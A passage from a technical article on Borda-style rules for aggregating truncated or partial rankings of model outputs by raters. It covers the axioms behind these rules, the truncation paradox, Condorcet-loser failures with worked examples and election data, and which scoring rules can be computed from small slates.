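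Under top-cancellation, a rater who ranks only A and B, with A first, has as much influence on the comparison between A and B as one who ranks B first and A second and then carefully orders 18 more outputs. If short ballots tend to come from careless raters, a developer might prefer to give those raters less influence.

Unlike Young's cancellation axiom, top-cancellation does not make anonymity redundant. Terzopoulou and Endriss show this with a rule that works like optimistic Borda but counts one rater double whenever that rater names a single favourite. In that case, the set of outputs that all raters share at the top contains at most one output, so top-cancellation has no pair to apply to and does not rule out the double counting.

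The paper also derives the class by replacing top-cancellation with a form of Condorcet-loser consistency that covers only the outputs all raters share at the top.

### Choosing the points for unranked outputs

One more axiom is enough to select each of the three rules. To see how they differ, suppose a rater submits A > {B, C, D} and then ranks B second.

| Rule | Points for A, B, C, D before | Points after |
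|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 0, 0 |
| Averaged | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Optimistic | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 1 |

**Bot-indifference** is satisfied by pessimistic Borda and no other rule in the class. Under this condition, an unranked output should do equally well however many other outputs share the bottom with it. If the rater adds B to the ranking but leaves C unranked, and B does not win, then C should win afterwards if and only if it won before. Pessimistic Borda satisfies this because C stays at 0 points. No other rule does, because if the rater keeps adding outputs until only one is left at the bottom, that output is last on a complete ballot and gets 0 points, so it must also have had 0 points before the others were added.

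Giving unranked outputs zero points is reasonable if raters consider every output and leave out only those they would reject, since being rejected along with ten others is no better than being rejected alone. It is much less reasonable if raters are asked to rank only the best two of twenty. First place then earns 19 points, second place earns 18, and the third-best output gets 0. The gap between second and third is eighteen times the gap between first and second only because raters could rank just two outputs.

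**Dom-power** selects optimistic Borda. It requires that when the rater adds B below A, A wins afterwards if and only if it won before. The rater had already placed A above B and now adds only that B is better than C and D. Optimistic Borda leaves A and B with 3 and 2 points and takes a point from each of C and D. Under pessimistic Borda, A's lead over B falls from 3 points to 1, although the rater's opinion of the two has not changed.

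The published axiom is slightly too strong, and optimistic Borda itself violates it. Suppose a second rater submits C > B > A > D. Before the first rater adds B, A and B have 4 points each, C has 5 and D has 2, so C wins. Adding B lowers C to 4 points, level with A and B, so A becomes a winner, which the axiom forbids. The theorem holds if we apply the axiom only when none of the outputs that remain unranked wins before or after the change. The published proof applies it only in such cases.

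A stronger objection to optimistic Borda is that it gives short ballots very little influence. Suppose 18 of 19 raters rank only A, their favourite of twenty outputs, while the last rater ranks all twenty, with B first and A last. Each short ballot puts A one point ahead of B, but the complete ballot puts B 19 points ahead of A, so B wins by 343 to 342. The 18 raters could have prevented this by ranking more outputs, but only if the form accepted more than one choice.

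**Full-cancellation** requires all outputs to win if every pair is tied, counting only the raters who ordered that pair. Together with neutrality, reinforcement and monotonicity, it determines averaged Borda without assuming anonymity or continuity. For example, suppose two raters submit A > {B, C}, one submits B > C > A and one submits C > B > A. A ties with B and with C at 2 to 2, and B ties with C at 1 to 1, so all three must win. If an unranked output gets s points, A has 4 points and B and C have 3 + 2s each, so s must be 0.5. A alone would win under pessimistic Borda, and B and C would win under optimistic Borda.

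Full-cancellation treats a rater who left B and C unordered as taking neither side, just like a rater who declared them tied. We can accept this without believing that the rater was indifferent. Averaged Borda gives each unranked output the mean of the points it would get across all possible completions of the ballot, so it also suits a developer who has no idea what the rater's order is but thinks the rater has one in mind.

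The developer can often guess how raters would order the outputs they left out. If most people who rank B and C put B higher, those who left both out would probably agree, and treating the two as tied understates B's support. The error is larger when raters tend to stop at the same place. If raters can rank only two of twenty outputs, all of them might consider the same output third best, and averaged Borda would still give it no more points than any other output that nobody ranked.

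### Ranking fewer outputs to help a favourite

A rater may also leave outputs unranked on purpose. The truncation paradox occurs when one or more raters can make an output they prefer win by submitting only the top part of their true ranking, without misreporting any comparison.

In the earlier ten-rater example (five for A > B > C, one for A > C > B and four for B > C > A), Borda picks B over A by 13 points to 12. Under pessimistic Borda, if two of the five raters who put B second name only A, B loses two points and A wins by 12 to 11. Under averaged Borda, each short ballot takes only half a point from B, so A needs three of them to win. Under optimistic Borda, B keeps its 13 points even if all five raters name only A, and C gains five points but still trails with 10. The manipulation isn't necessarily bad for the group, since here it produces A, the Condorcet winner.

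Optimistic counting prevents the paradox for any scoring rule that picks its winner in a single round. Suppose X wins, and some raters who prefer Y to X cut their ballots between the two. Kamwa points out that the outputs above the cut, including Y, keep their points. X moves into the next free position, where it gets at least as many points as before, so Y still trails X. Modified Borda is also immune because it always picks the same winners as optimistic Borda. Kamwa's 2022 paper *Scoring Rules, Ballot Truncation, and the Truncation Paradox* confirms this, and finds that of the four models it compares, only optimistic counting protects single-round scoring rules.

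The immunity disappears if a developer uses the scores to eliminate outputs one at a time. A group can then shorten its ballots to lift a weak output above a strong one, so the strong one is eliminated early. Kamwa calculates how often the paradox is possible with three candidates and very many voters, assuming every division of the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely.

| Borda points for truncated ballots | Single round | Lowest score eliminated first |
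|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 37.1% | 6.0% |
| Averaged | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| Optimistic | 0 | 4.8% |

Fox and Bruyns looked for the paradox, compromise failures and spoiler effects in 421 American elections held between 2004 and 2023. A compromise failure occurs when voters can replace the winner with a candidate they like better by moving that candidate to first place, above their real favourite. A spoiler effect occurs when removing one or more losing candidates changes the winner.

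| Problem | Unranked get 0 | Averaged Borda | Modified Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation paradox | 46.6% | 22.3% | impossible |
| Compromise failure | 10% | 13.8% | 20.4% |
| Spoiler effect | 3.3% | 4.3% | 9.6% |

The column "Unranked get 0" is harsher on unranked candidates than pessimistic Borda. Fox and Bruyns give 1 point for last place on a complete ballot, so leaving a candidate out gives them one point less than ranking them last. In a two-candidate election in San Leandro, California, Thomas therefore wins by 30,286 points to 30,226, although Aguilar has more first places (11,902 to 11,358). Pessimistic Borda would pick Aguilar, so the 46.6% figure is probably too high for pessimistic Borda.

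The percentages also count opportunities for manipulation, not successful manipulations. Some would have required thousands of voters to coordinate, and the voters had cast their ballots under a different system. The treatment of unranked candidates usually didn't change the winner. In 91% of the elections, these three rules and two others with larger gaps at the top all picked the same candidate.

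Still, modified Borda's immunity has a drawback, because short ballots create only small leads. Fox and Bruyns suggest that its margins of victory are small, and so easier to overturn, because it awards the fewest points. That can't be the whole explanation, since optimistic Borda awards the most points of any of the rules but creates the same small leads and picks the same winners. Under both rules, a ballot naming one favourite out of twenty puts it 1 point ahead of each rival, compared with 19 under pessimistic Borda and 10 under averaged Borda. The favourite's average lead on a complete ballot is also 10, so averaged Borda gives a first choice the same average lead at every ballot length.

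Modified Borda also gives people a reason to rank outputs they have no opinion about, because each output they add increases their favourite's lead over those left unranked. Fox and Bruyns note that this pressures voters to order the lower candidates arbitrarily. With a long list of model outputs, the rankings near the bottom might be mostly noise.

### Would paid raters do this?

A rater who shortens a ballot to help a favourite has to care which output wins and suspect that a strong rival is among the outputs left out. Usually several raters have to do the same. A contractor who is paid by the hour and never sees the other ballots has little reason to bother. Volunteers with strong views on a political question, or users who hope to change how a product behaves, are more likely to have a motive, but they would also need some idea of how the developer counts the ballots.

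Saving effort is a more likely reason for a paid rater to stop early, and it changes which rule looks risky. Under pessimistic Borda, a rater who ranks only one output out of twenty puts it 19 points ahead of each of the others. A careful rater who orders all twenty puts the same output just 1 point ahead of the runner-up. Modified Borda gives the hurried rater much less influence, but it does the same to a careful rater who could identify only the best output.

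A developer can avoid both problems by asking every rater to rank the same number of outputs. Nobody can then gain influence by submitting a shorter or longer ballot, and the points for unranked outputs only determine how much second and lower places are worth relative to first. If everyone ranks the best two of four outputs, and a place's worth is the number of points it earns above an unranked output, second place is worth two-thirds as much as first under pessimistic Borda, three-fifths under averaged Borda and half under optimistic Borda. If everyone marks one favourite, as in Community Alignment, every rule in the Borda class picks the output with the most first places.

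## Which rules for truncated rankings pick a Condorcet loser

Ordinary Borda never picks a Condorcet loser on complete rankings. Pessimistic, averaged, optimistic and modified Borda choose the same winners as ordinary Borda when every ballot is complete, but only averaged Borda keeps this guarantee on truncated ballots.

### Pessimistic Borda and the rater who stops early

Terzopoulou and Endriss give a counterexample for pessimistic Borda with nine raters and four outputs. As before, braces mark the unranked outputs.

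| Raters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > {B, C, D} |
| 2 | B > C > D > A |
| 1 | C > D > B > A |
| 1 | D > B > C > A |
| 1 | D > C > B > A |

A loses to each rival by 5 to 4, so it is the Condorcet loser. It gets 3 points from each of its four supporters, for a total of 12. B, C and D each get a total of 10 points from the other five ballots, so A wins.

This happens because A's supporters rank only A. If they had ranked all four outputs, each ballot would have given B, C and D a total of 3 points, but pessimistic Borda gives them none. Averaged Borda gives B, C and D 1 point each per A-only ballot, which raises all three to 14 and leaves A last.

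The defeats can be much larger when there are more outputs. Suppose 100 raters compare twenty outputs, and 35 of them name only their favourite, A, while the other 65 rank all twenty with A last. A gets 35 × 19 = 665 points. If the 65 divide the higher places evenly among the other outputs, each rival gets 650. Pessimistic Borda therefore picks A, although it loses to every rival by 65 to 35.

Having few raters can prevent a Condorcet loser from winning, but only when there are also few outputs. *The Borda rule and the pairwise-majority-loser revisited* (Okamoto and Sakai, 2019) shows that no scoring rule picks a Condorcet loser when six voters completely rank three alternatives. Each rule other than Borda can pick one only above some number of voters. Pessimistic Borda behaves similarly on truncated ballots. With three outputs, a Condorcet loser needs at least eleven ballots to win alone.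 For example, if five raters name only A, three submit B > C > A and three submit C > B > A, then A wins with 10 points to 9 for each rival. With twenty outputs, five raters are enough. If two name only A and three rank A last, A gets 38 points and each rival gets 30, provided the three raters' higher places are spread evenly among the rivals.

### Optimistic Borda and points for being left out

Fox and Bruyns give a fourteen-ballot example in which modified Borda picks a Condorcet loser. Optimistic Borda picks it too, because the two rules always choose the same winners.

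| Raters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 5 | B > {A, C} |
| 5 | C > {A, B} |
| 2 | A > B > C |
| 2 | A > C > B |

Four raters place A above B, and five place B above A. The five who named only C leave A and B unordered. A therefore loses to B by 5 to 4, and to C by the same score.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Averaged | 13 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Optimistic | 18 | 17 | 17 |
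| Modified | 12 | 11 | 11 |

Optimistic Borda gives a full point for a tie, which helps A on ten ballots but B and C on only five each. With three outputs, a Condorcet loser needs at least fourteen ballots to be the sole winner under this rule.

With more outputs, a Condorcet loser can again win despite larger defeats. Suppose there are twenty outputs and, for each of A's nineteen rivals, nineteen raters name only that rival. Two more raters rank A first and put the rest in opposite orders. A loses to every rival by 19 to 2. Under optimistic Borda, A gets 18 points from each of the 361 short ballots and 19 from each of the two complete ones, so it wins with 6,536 points to each rival's 6,535.

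Whether A is a Condorcet loser in these examples depends on what counts as a majority. The stricter convention requires more than half of all raters. Under that convention A is not a Condorcet loser, because only five of the fourteen raters place B above A.

Optimistic Borda never picks a Condorcet loser under the stricter convention. On each ballot, it gives an output m−1 points, minus one for every output the rater placed above it. If, for each rival, more than half of the n raters place that rival above A, then A loses more than n(m−1)/2 points. A ballot orders at most m(m−1)/2 pairs, and the lower output in each pair loses one point, so over all n ballots the average output loses at most n(m−1)/2 points. Some output therefore loses fewer points than A and finishes ahead of it.

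Fox and Bruyns prove a special case of this: modified Borda never picks an output that more than half of the raters rank last. Pessimistic Borda can pick such an output, since five of the nine raters in the earlier example put its winner last.

This is an advantage of optimistic over pessimistic Borda, but the stricter convention can miss very lopsided results. In the 363-rater example, only two raters ranked A, while nineteen ranked each rival first. No rival beats A under the stricter convention because most raters expressed no preference between A and that rival, which seems a poor reason to accept A as the winner.

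### Two proofs for averaged Borda

Averaged Borda never picks a Condorcet loser. The proof is the same as for ordinary Borda, because the same formula gives an output's total from its pairwise margins. A Condorcet loser has only negative margins, so its total is below average and some other output scores higher.

The proof doesn't require the unranked outputs to be at the bottom. It also covers the partially ordered ballots that Cullinan and colleagues study.

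Fox and Bruyns prove the result for truncated ballots by turning them into complete ones. They count every complete ballot twice and replace each truncated ballot with two complete ballots. Both keep the rater's order for the ranked outputs. One then lists the unranked outputs in some order, and the other lists them in reverse.

Replacing each truncated ballot with two complete ballots that list the unranked outputs in opposite orders doubles every output's points. Each of the m−k unranked outputs gets a total of m−k−1 points from the two ballots, which is twice what averaged Borda gives it. The replacement also doubles every pairwise margin, because two outputs that the rater left unordered each beat the other once. The new ballots therefore have the same Condorcet loser, if there is one, and ordinary Borda picks the same winner on them as averaged Borda does on the originals. Ordinary Borda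 never picks a Condorcet loser on complete ballots, so averaged Borda never picks one on truncated ballots.

In the fourteen-ballot example, the five ballots that name only B become five for B > A > C and five for B > C > A. Doing the same for the ballots that name only C, and counting each complete ballot twice, gives 28 ballots. A has 26 points and B and C have 29 each. All three totals are twice the averaged ones. A loses to both B and C by 15 to 13.

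Fox and Bruyns use a different completion for their theorem about outputs that most raters rank last. When a rater leaves out the supposed winner A, they put it at the top of that rater's unranked outputs. A then gains at least as many points as any other output under modified Borda, and the number of raters who put it last does not change. This completion can't be used to rule out Condorcet losers as winners, because it adds pairwise votes for A. On the fourteen ballots, it would produce five ballots of B > A > C and five of C > A > B, and A would beat both rivals by 9 to 5.

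### Why no other scoring rule has the guarantee

A scoring rule that never picks a Condorcet loser must satisfy full-cancellation, which requires all outputs to tie for first when every pairwise margin is zero. If a rule violates full-cancellation on some set of ballots, we can use that set to build another on which the rule picks a Condorcet loser.

Optimistic Borda violates full-cancellation on the four ballots used earlier: two for A > {B, C}, one for B > C > A and one for C > B > A. A gets 4 points, and B and C get 5 each.

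1. Choose one of the winners, say B.
2. Relabel the other outputs in every possible way and pool the resulting ballots. Here we only have to add a copy in which A and C have swapped names. B now has 10 points, and A and C have 9 each.
3. Copy the pool until a single ballot can't overturn B's lead. With three copies, B has 30 points and the others have 27.
4. Add one ballot that ranks B last, such as A > C > B. B still has 30 points, while A has 29 and C has 28. All the margins were zero before, so B now loses to each rival by one vote. The Condorcet loser wins.

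The second step works for any number of outputs. The chosen winner never has fewer points than a rival in any relabelled copy. At least one output started with fewer points than the winner, and each rival takes that output's place in some copy. The winner therefore has more points than every rival once we pool the copies, while the pairwise margins remain zero. In its proof for complete rankings, *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* also copies a balanced set of ballots and adds a single ballot that ranks the winner last.

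Averaged Borda is the only monotonic scoring rule for truncated ballots that never picks a Condorcet loser. This follows from the characterization by Terzopoulou and Endriss, which applies because every scoring rule satisfies neutrality and reinforcement.

We can also calculate the points directly. Suppose two raters submit A > B > {C, D, E}, a third submits E > D > C > B > A and a fourth submits C > D > E > B > A. Every margin is zero, so all five outputs must tie. The rule must score the complete ballots by ordinary Borda, because every other scoring rule can pick a Condorcet loser on complete ballots alone. The two complete ballots together give A 0 points, B 2, and C, D and E 6 each. To produce a tie, each truncated ballot must give A one point more than B, and B two points more than each unranked output. If A gets the usual 4 points, B gets 3 and the unranked outputs get 1 each, as under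 averaged Borda. The same calculation works for any number of ranked outputs if we take the truncated ballot twice and add the reverses of two complete versions that list the unranked outputs in opposite orders.

*Voting, the Symmetric Group, and Representation Theory* (2007) states a closely related result for elections in which every voter ranks the same number of top candidates. Averaged Borda never puts a Condorcet winner last in these elections, and the only other score vectors with this property are those that always give the same ranking as averaged Borda. The paper derives this algebraically by working out which scores can be calculated from pairwise results. The weaker form of Condorcet-loser consistency that Terzopoulou and Endriss used to derive the Borda class does not apply to the nine-ballot example, because its raters share no outputs at the top.

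The result assumes that raters may submit ballots of different lengths. If every rater ranks the same number of outputs, with at least two ranked and at least two unranked, pessimistic and optimistic Borda can still pick a Condorcet loser. The construction changes only in its last step, where we add a balanced set of ballots that all leave the chosen winner unranked. If every rater names just one favourite, neither rule can pick a Condorcet loser, because the output with the most first places never has a negative margin against another output.

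That last guarantee covers only the comparisons that raters recorded. Take the earlier example in which plurality picks a Condorcet loser, with four raters for X > Y > Z, three for Y > Z > X and two for Z > Y > X. If the interface accepts only a favourite, X beats Y by 4 to 3 and Z by 4 to 2. X is then the Condorcet winner on the recorded ballots, even though it is the Condorcet loser on the raters' full rankings. Averaged Borda therefore picks X, and the only remedy is to collect second choices.

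### How often it happened in 421 elections

Fox and Bruyns studied 421 American elections, ranging from school board and city council races to presidential primaries. Many were held in Minneapolis, New York, San Francisco, Oakland and Alaska.

They tested averaged Borda, modified Borda, the harsher version of pessimistic Borda, and two rules that give more weight to the top places. With six candidates, the exponential rule gives 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the quadratic rule gives 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1. Both give each unranked candidate the average of the remaining points.

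| Failure | Unranked get 0 | Averaged | Modified | Exponential | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet loser wins | 2 elections | impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate whom most voters rank last wins | 1.8% | impossible | impossible | 0 | 0 |
| Condorcet winner loses | 4.8% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Candidate whom most voters rank first loses | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0 | 0 |

A zero means the failure is possible but did not occur. The percentages cover only elections in which the failure could have happened. For example, 419 elections had a Condorcet winner and 109 had a candidate whom most voters ranked last.

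In the first column, Fox and Bruyns report a Condorcet-loser failure rate of 1.8% among the 420 elections that had a Condorcet loser, but no whole number of elections gives that percentage. They also report that all these failures occurred in two-candidate elections, where a Condorcet loser is always the candidate whom most voters ranked last. Their 1.8% rate for electing a candidate whom most voters ranked last corresponds to two of 109 elections, so there must have been two Condorcet-loser failures, or about 0.5% of 420.

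One of the two was the San Leandro race. Pessimistic Borda would have avoided both, because with two candidates it picks the one with more first places. We can't conclude that it would have avoided a Condorcet loser in every election, since it might have picked different winners from the harsher version in the others.

The exponential and quadratic versions can pick a Condorcet loser even on complete ballots, because they are not Borda rules. With three candidates, both give 4, 2 and 1 points. Suppose four voters submit A > B > C, three submit A > C > B, four submit B > C > A and four submit C > B > A. A loses to each rival 8 to 7, but wins with 36 points to B's 35 and C's 34.

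All five versions satisfy monotonicity and participation, as they do on complete ballots. The exponential and quadratic versions share the weaknesses already reported for averaged Borda. For the exponential version, Fox and Bruyns found compromise failures in 17.6% of elections, spoiler effects in 4.8% and truncation paradoxes in 12.1%. For the quadratic version, the figures were 16.6%, 5.1% and 17.8%.

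### Averaged Borda still misses Condorcet winners

Averaged Borda failed to pick the Condorcet winner in 13 of 419 elections. One of these was the Alaska race between Vance and Flora, the only election in which a candidate with more than half of the first-place votes lost under this rule.

In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president, all five versions failed to pick the Condorcet winner, Donovan Richards. He beat Elizabeth Crowley by 1,069 votes (92,222 to 91,153), and both beat the third candidate, Jimmy Van Bramer, Crowley by 66,046 votes and Richards by 60,329. Averaged Borda adds each candidate's margins, so Crowley's larger win over Van Bramer outweighed her narrow loss to Richards.

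The exponential version missed the fewest Condorcet winners, but extra points for first place don't always help. In the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, the exponential and quadratic versions picked Shawn Bunney, who had the most first-place votes. The other three versions picked Pat McCarthy, the Condorcet winner.

Fox and Bruyns compare their results with an earlier study of instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. In that study, instant-runoff voting failed to pick the Condorcet winner in 1.1% of elections. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of elections, but the results give no reason to choose averaged Borda for its record with Condorcet winners. A developer who always wants to pick the Condorcet winner needs a different kind of rule, such as one that checks for a Condorcet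 winner first and uses Borda only if there is none.

### From voters to raters

The proofs apply to any ballots, but the percentages from elections are much less likely to carry over to rankings of model outputs, partly because the groups of raters are much smaller. A one-vote defeat would have been remarkable in the Queens primary, which had 195,096 ballots, but it is ordinary among nine or eleven raters, and most of the small examples above depend on one-vote defeats. A developer also repeats the count for thousands of prompts, so a failure that occurred twice in 420 elections could occur many times in one dataset.

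Raters may also leave outputs unranked for different reasons. In the Alaska race, 79% of Vance's supporters named nobody else, compared with 41% of Flora's. Pessimistic Borda is most likely to pick a Condorcet loser when one candidate's supporters stop early and everyone else ranks that candidate last. Political loyalty can produce this pattern, and raters with strong views on a political prompt might do the same. Raters who stop because they are tired probably do so whichever output they like best, so their short ballots would not consistently favour any one output, though they could by chance in a small group.

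Political candidates also differ from model outputs. A Condorcet winner existed in all but two of the 421 elections. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), a simulation study based on survey data, finds one in more than 99% of its simulated elections. That study counts truncated ballots by pessimistic Borda, so the convention is still in use. Voters can often place politicians on a common scale from left to right, which makes majority cycles less likely. Answers to the same prompt may differ in accuracy, tone and length at once, and raters may weigh these differently, so there is less reason to expect a Condorcet winner.

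A developer with several raters per prompt can check whether each prompt has a Condorcet loser and whether the chosen rule picks it, because the same ballots determine both the scores and the pairwise margins. If pessimistic Borda picks a Condorcet loser on 1% of prompts, switching to averaged Borda removes those cases and requires no new rankings.

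## When each rater sees only a few of the outputs

Averaged Borda suits top-truncated rankings, but when each rater has ranked only a slate, applying it to all the outputs gives poor results.

Suppose a model produces twenty outputs and each rater ranks a slate of four. If we treat the slate as the top of a truncated ballot, averaged Borda gives the four outputs 19, 18, 17 and 16 points, and each of the sixteen unseen outputs 7.5. Even the last output in the slate gets 8.5 points more than an output the rater never saw. An output that appears in ten slates and comes last every time therefore gets 85 points more than it would if no rater had seen it. One that appears in five slates and comes first every time gains only 57.5, so it ends up with a lower total.

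The solution is to award points only within the slate, for example 3, 2, 1 and 0, and to divide each output's total by the number of slates it appeared in. The output that always came last then averages 0 points, and the one that always came first averages 3. Bentert and Skowron (2020), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, study this procedure with any choice of points for the slate positions.

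Giving half a point to each output in every pair the rater left open also avoids the worst of the problem. The four outputs in the slate then get 11, 10, 9 and 8 points, and each unseen output gets 9.5. An output gains from being shown only if it finishes in the top half of its slate. The points would be different on a top-truncated ballot, because there the four ranked outputs count as preferred to the other sixteen.

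### From slate points to a rule for full rankings

Suppose each rater could rank all m outputs if asked, but sees only a random slate of t, with every possible slate equally likely. An output in position j of the rater's full ranking has j−1 outputs above it and m−j below. It takes position i in the slate if the slate contains i−1 of the outputs above it and t−i of those below. The number of slates for which this happens is

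C(j−1, i−1) · C(m−j, t−i),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. If position i in the slate earns β_i points, an output in position j of the full ranking gets, on average over the slates that contain it,

[Σ_i β_i · C(j−1, i−1) · C(m−j, t−i)] / C(m−1, t−1) points.

The denominator is the same for every position, so it doesn't affect the winner. Bentert and Skowron prove that the expected score from random slates equals the score these points would give on the full rankings. A developer who chooses points for a slate is therefore also choosing a positional scoring rule for the full rankings, even though raters never submit them.

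With four outputs, we can compare two common ways of asking raters for a preference. They can see two of the outputs and pick the better one, or see three and pick the best.

| Position in the full ranking | Pairs in which it is the better one | Slates of three in which it is the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose there are four outputs, and an output scores a point each time a rater picks it as the best in a slate. Over all possible pairs, a rater's ranking gives the outputs scores of (3, 2, 1, 0), from best to worst, which is the Borda count. Over all possible slates of three, the scores are (3, 1, 0, 0), which isn't Borda, because the rater's second-best output wins only in the one slate that leaves out the best.

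The difference grows with the number of outputs. If each rater sees four of twenty outputs and picks the best, first place in the full ranking scores C(19, 3) = 969 and tenth place scores C(10, 3) = 120, about 12% as much. Under Borda, tenth place scores 53% as much as first. The bottom three places score zero, because an output needs at least three others below it to win a slate of four.

If raters rank all three outputs in the slate, and the positions earn 2, 1 and 0 points, the formula gives (6, 4, 2, 0), which is again Borda. Equal steps between positions give Borda for slates of any size, because an output's points then measure how many rivals it beats in the slate, and a random slate is equally likely to include any rival. Unequal steps never give Borda, because different slate points always lead to different points on the full rankings. Since Borda is the only scoring rule that never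 picks a Condorcet loser on complete rankings, any slate points with unequal steps can pick one.

### A Condorcet loser that wins best-of-three

Suppose 27 raters compare four outputs, X, B, C and D.

| Raters | Position of X | Positions of B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | First | Each is second 4 times |
| 15 | Last | Each is first 5 times and second 5 times |

X loses to each rival by 15 to 12, so it is the Condorcet loser. With points (3, 1, 0, 0), X gets 12 × 3 = 36. B gets 15 from its five first places and 9 from its nine second places, for a total of 24. C and D also get 24, so X wins.

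Each output's total is also the number of slates it would win if every rater judged all four possible slates of three. X's supporters pick it whenever they see it, while its opponents divide their choices among the other outputs. On the slate of X, B and C, for example, X gets 12 votes. B gets at most 10, from the five opponents who put it first and up to five who put it second behind D.

A developer who turned these choices into pairwise comparisons would not notice the problem. If a rater picks X from X, B and C, the developer records X above B and X above C. If the rater picks C, the developer records no order between X and B. Over all the slates, X is above B 24 times and B is above X only 15 times. X looks like the Condorcet winner, although 15 of the 27 raters prefer B to X.

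If the same raters judge pairs, X again wins 36 times, but its rivals win 42 times each on average, so X can't come first. If the raters rank all three outputs in each slate, with 2, 1 and 0 points, X gets 72 and its rivals average 84. With slates of three, also asking raters for the second-best output is therefore enough to rule out this failure. Changing the points for unpicked outputs would not help, since two unpicked outputs in the same slate must get the same points.

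### What small slates can never reveal

*Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) determines exactly which scoring rules a developer can compute from slates of t outputs. It assumes that the developer can choose the slates and learn the exact share of raters who would give each possible ranking of each slate. Even then, the only computable scoring rules are those that the slate formula produces for some choice of points. For any other scoring rule, there are cases in which no method finds the winner with probability above 1/m, which is no better than guessing.

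Their result means that some choice of slate points produces a given score vector exactly when its points are a polynomial of degree at most t−1 in the position j. Pairs allow only points on a straight line, so the rule must be Borda or its reverse. Slates of three also allow quadratic curves, such as (3, 1, 0, 0).

Plurality, veto and k-approval each need a polynomial of degree m−1, so a developer can't compute them from any slate smaller than the full set. For example, pairs are not enough to compute plurality with three outputs. Suppose four raters would submit A > B > C, A > C > B, B > C > A and C > B > A. A has two first places and the others have one each, so A is the plurality winner, but every pair is tied 2 to 2. Swapping the names A and B on all four ballots makes B the winner, and swapping A and C instead makes C the winner. Every pair is still tied after either swap, so a developer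 who sees only pairs gets the same data in all three cases and can be right in only one of them.

For larger sets, Halpern and colleagues use ballots on which A and B are always adjacent. A is above B if an even number of other outputs are ranked above them both, and below B if the number is odd. If a slate leaves out even one other output, the developer can't tell whether the number was even or odd, and so can't distinguish these ballots from a set with A and B swapped. With twenty outputs, even unlimited rankings of slates of nineteen may not reveal which output has the most first places. Asking each rater for one favourite out of all twenty would reveal it directly. Halpern and colleagues prove a similar result for instant-runoff voting, which also depends on first places.

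When a rule is computable, the developer still needs to know how many different slates it requires. For Borda, the slates must together include every pair of outputs at least once. Otherwise, a deterministic method will pick the wrong output in some cases. Twenty outputs form 190 pairs, so comparing them two at a time would take 190 slates. Slates of four reduce that number, but the developer still needs at least 35, because each output must appear in at least seven slates to be compared with the other 19.

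Randomized methods do little better in the worst case. If raters compare half of the 190 pairs, a randomized method finds the Borda winner with a probability of at most 55% in the hardest cases. With three outputs, comparing one of the three pairs is no better than guessing, and comparing two gives a success rate of one half.

Finding a Condorcet winner takes far fewer comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe a method by Procaccia that starts with a knockout tournament, in which the majority winner of each pair advances. Only the tournament winner can be the Condorcet winner, so the developer compares it with the outputs it hasn't yet been compared with. This takes at most 34 pairs for twenty outputs. Checking whether a particular output is the Condorcet loser takes 19 pairs. A developer who can't cover all the pairs can still check the output that a rule has selected.

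### Random slates or everyone's top choices

If raters can rank only a few outputs, a developer can give each rater a random subset to rank or ask every rater for their top k from the full set. Bentert and Skowron compared the two approaches in simulations with 50 candidates and up to 1,000 voters, who ranked two, five or eight candidates each. They measured each approach by dividing its selected candidate's Borda score on the full rankings by the highest Borda score of any candidate.

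For Borda, top choices worked better when all rankings were equally likely. Random slates worked much better when preferences had more structure and there were more than a few hundred voters. In one structured model, voters and candidates had random positions on a line, and voters preferred nearby candidates. Top choices probably did badly there because a voter's two nearest candidates reveal little about a centrist who is moderately close to everyone. A random pair can include that centrist and a candidate from the far end.

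Random slates did less well under minimax. Top choices usually gave better results, although they did much worse than random slates in the model with positions on a line. Random slates gave good results only when about a thousand voters ranked eight candidates each. Minimax compares candidates by their worst defeats, so it needs a reliable estimate for every pair, and a random slate of eight includes only 28 of the 1,225 pairs.

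Exact Borda scores require many more voters. Bentert and Skowron estimate that with 21 candidates and one random pair per voter, about 72,000 voters are enough to get a winner's score to within 1% with 99.9% probability. This seems far too low, because each candidate would appear in only about 6,900 comparisons. If a candidate wins around half of them, the standard error of its win rate is 0.6 percentage points, which is already more than 1% of the rate (0.5 points). The usual formula for sampling error gives about a million voters.

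A developer rarely needs such precise scores, but a method can achieve a high score ratio without finding the winner. Bentert and Skowron point out that if two candidates are almost equally good, their method picks either one with almost the same probability. This is harmless if the two outputs are similar, but it matters more if one is the Condorcet winner.

Other researchers have measured how often voters' top choices are enough to identify the exact winner. In *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020) applied averaged Borda to ballots that ranked only the top one or two of seven candidates. They drew the rankings from a Mallows model, which makes a ranking less likely by a factor of φ for each pair of candidates it orders differently from a reference ranking. At φ = 0.7, about 59% of voters agree with the reference order of two neighbouring candidates.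 At φ = 0.9, only 53% do, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely.

| φ | Top 1, 100 voters | Top 2, 100 voters | Top 1, 500 voters | Top 2, 500 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 77% | 77% | 87% |
| 1 | 43% | 58% | 40% | 58% |

More voters help only if their rankings share some underlying order. With 20 candidates, 2,000 voters and φ = 0.9, averaged Borda could identify the winner from the top eight positions. Results were worse in small groups. For samples of 50 voters from a real 12-candidate election in Dublin, the top three positions identified the Borda winner only about 75% of the time. A prompt usually has far fewer than 50 raters, so the high success rates in the table are a poor guide to rating data.

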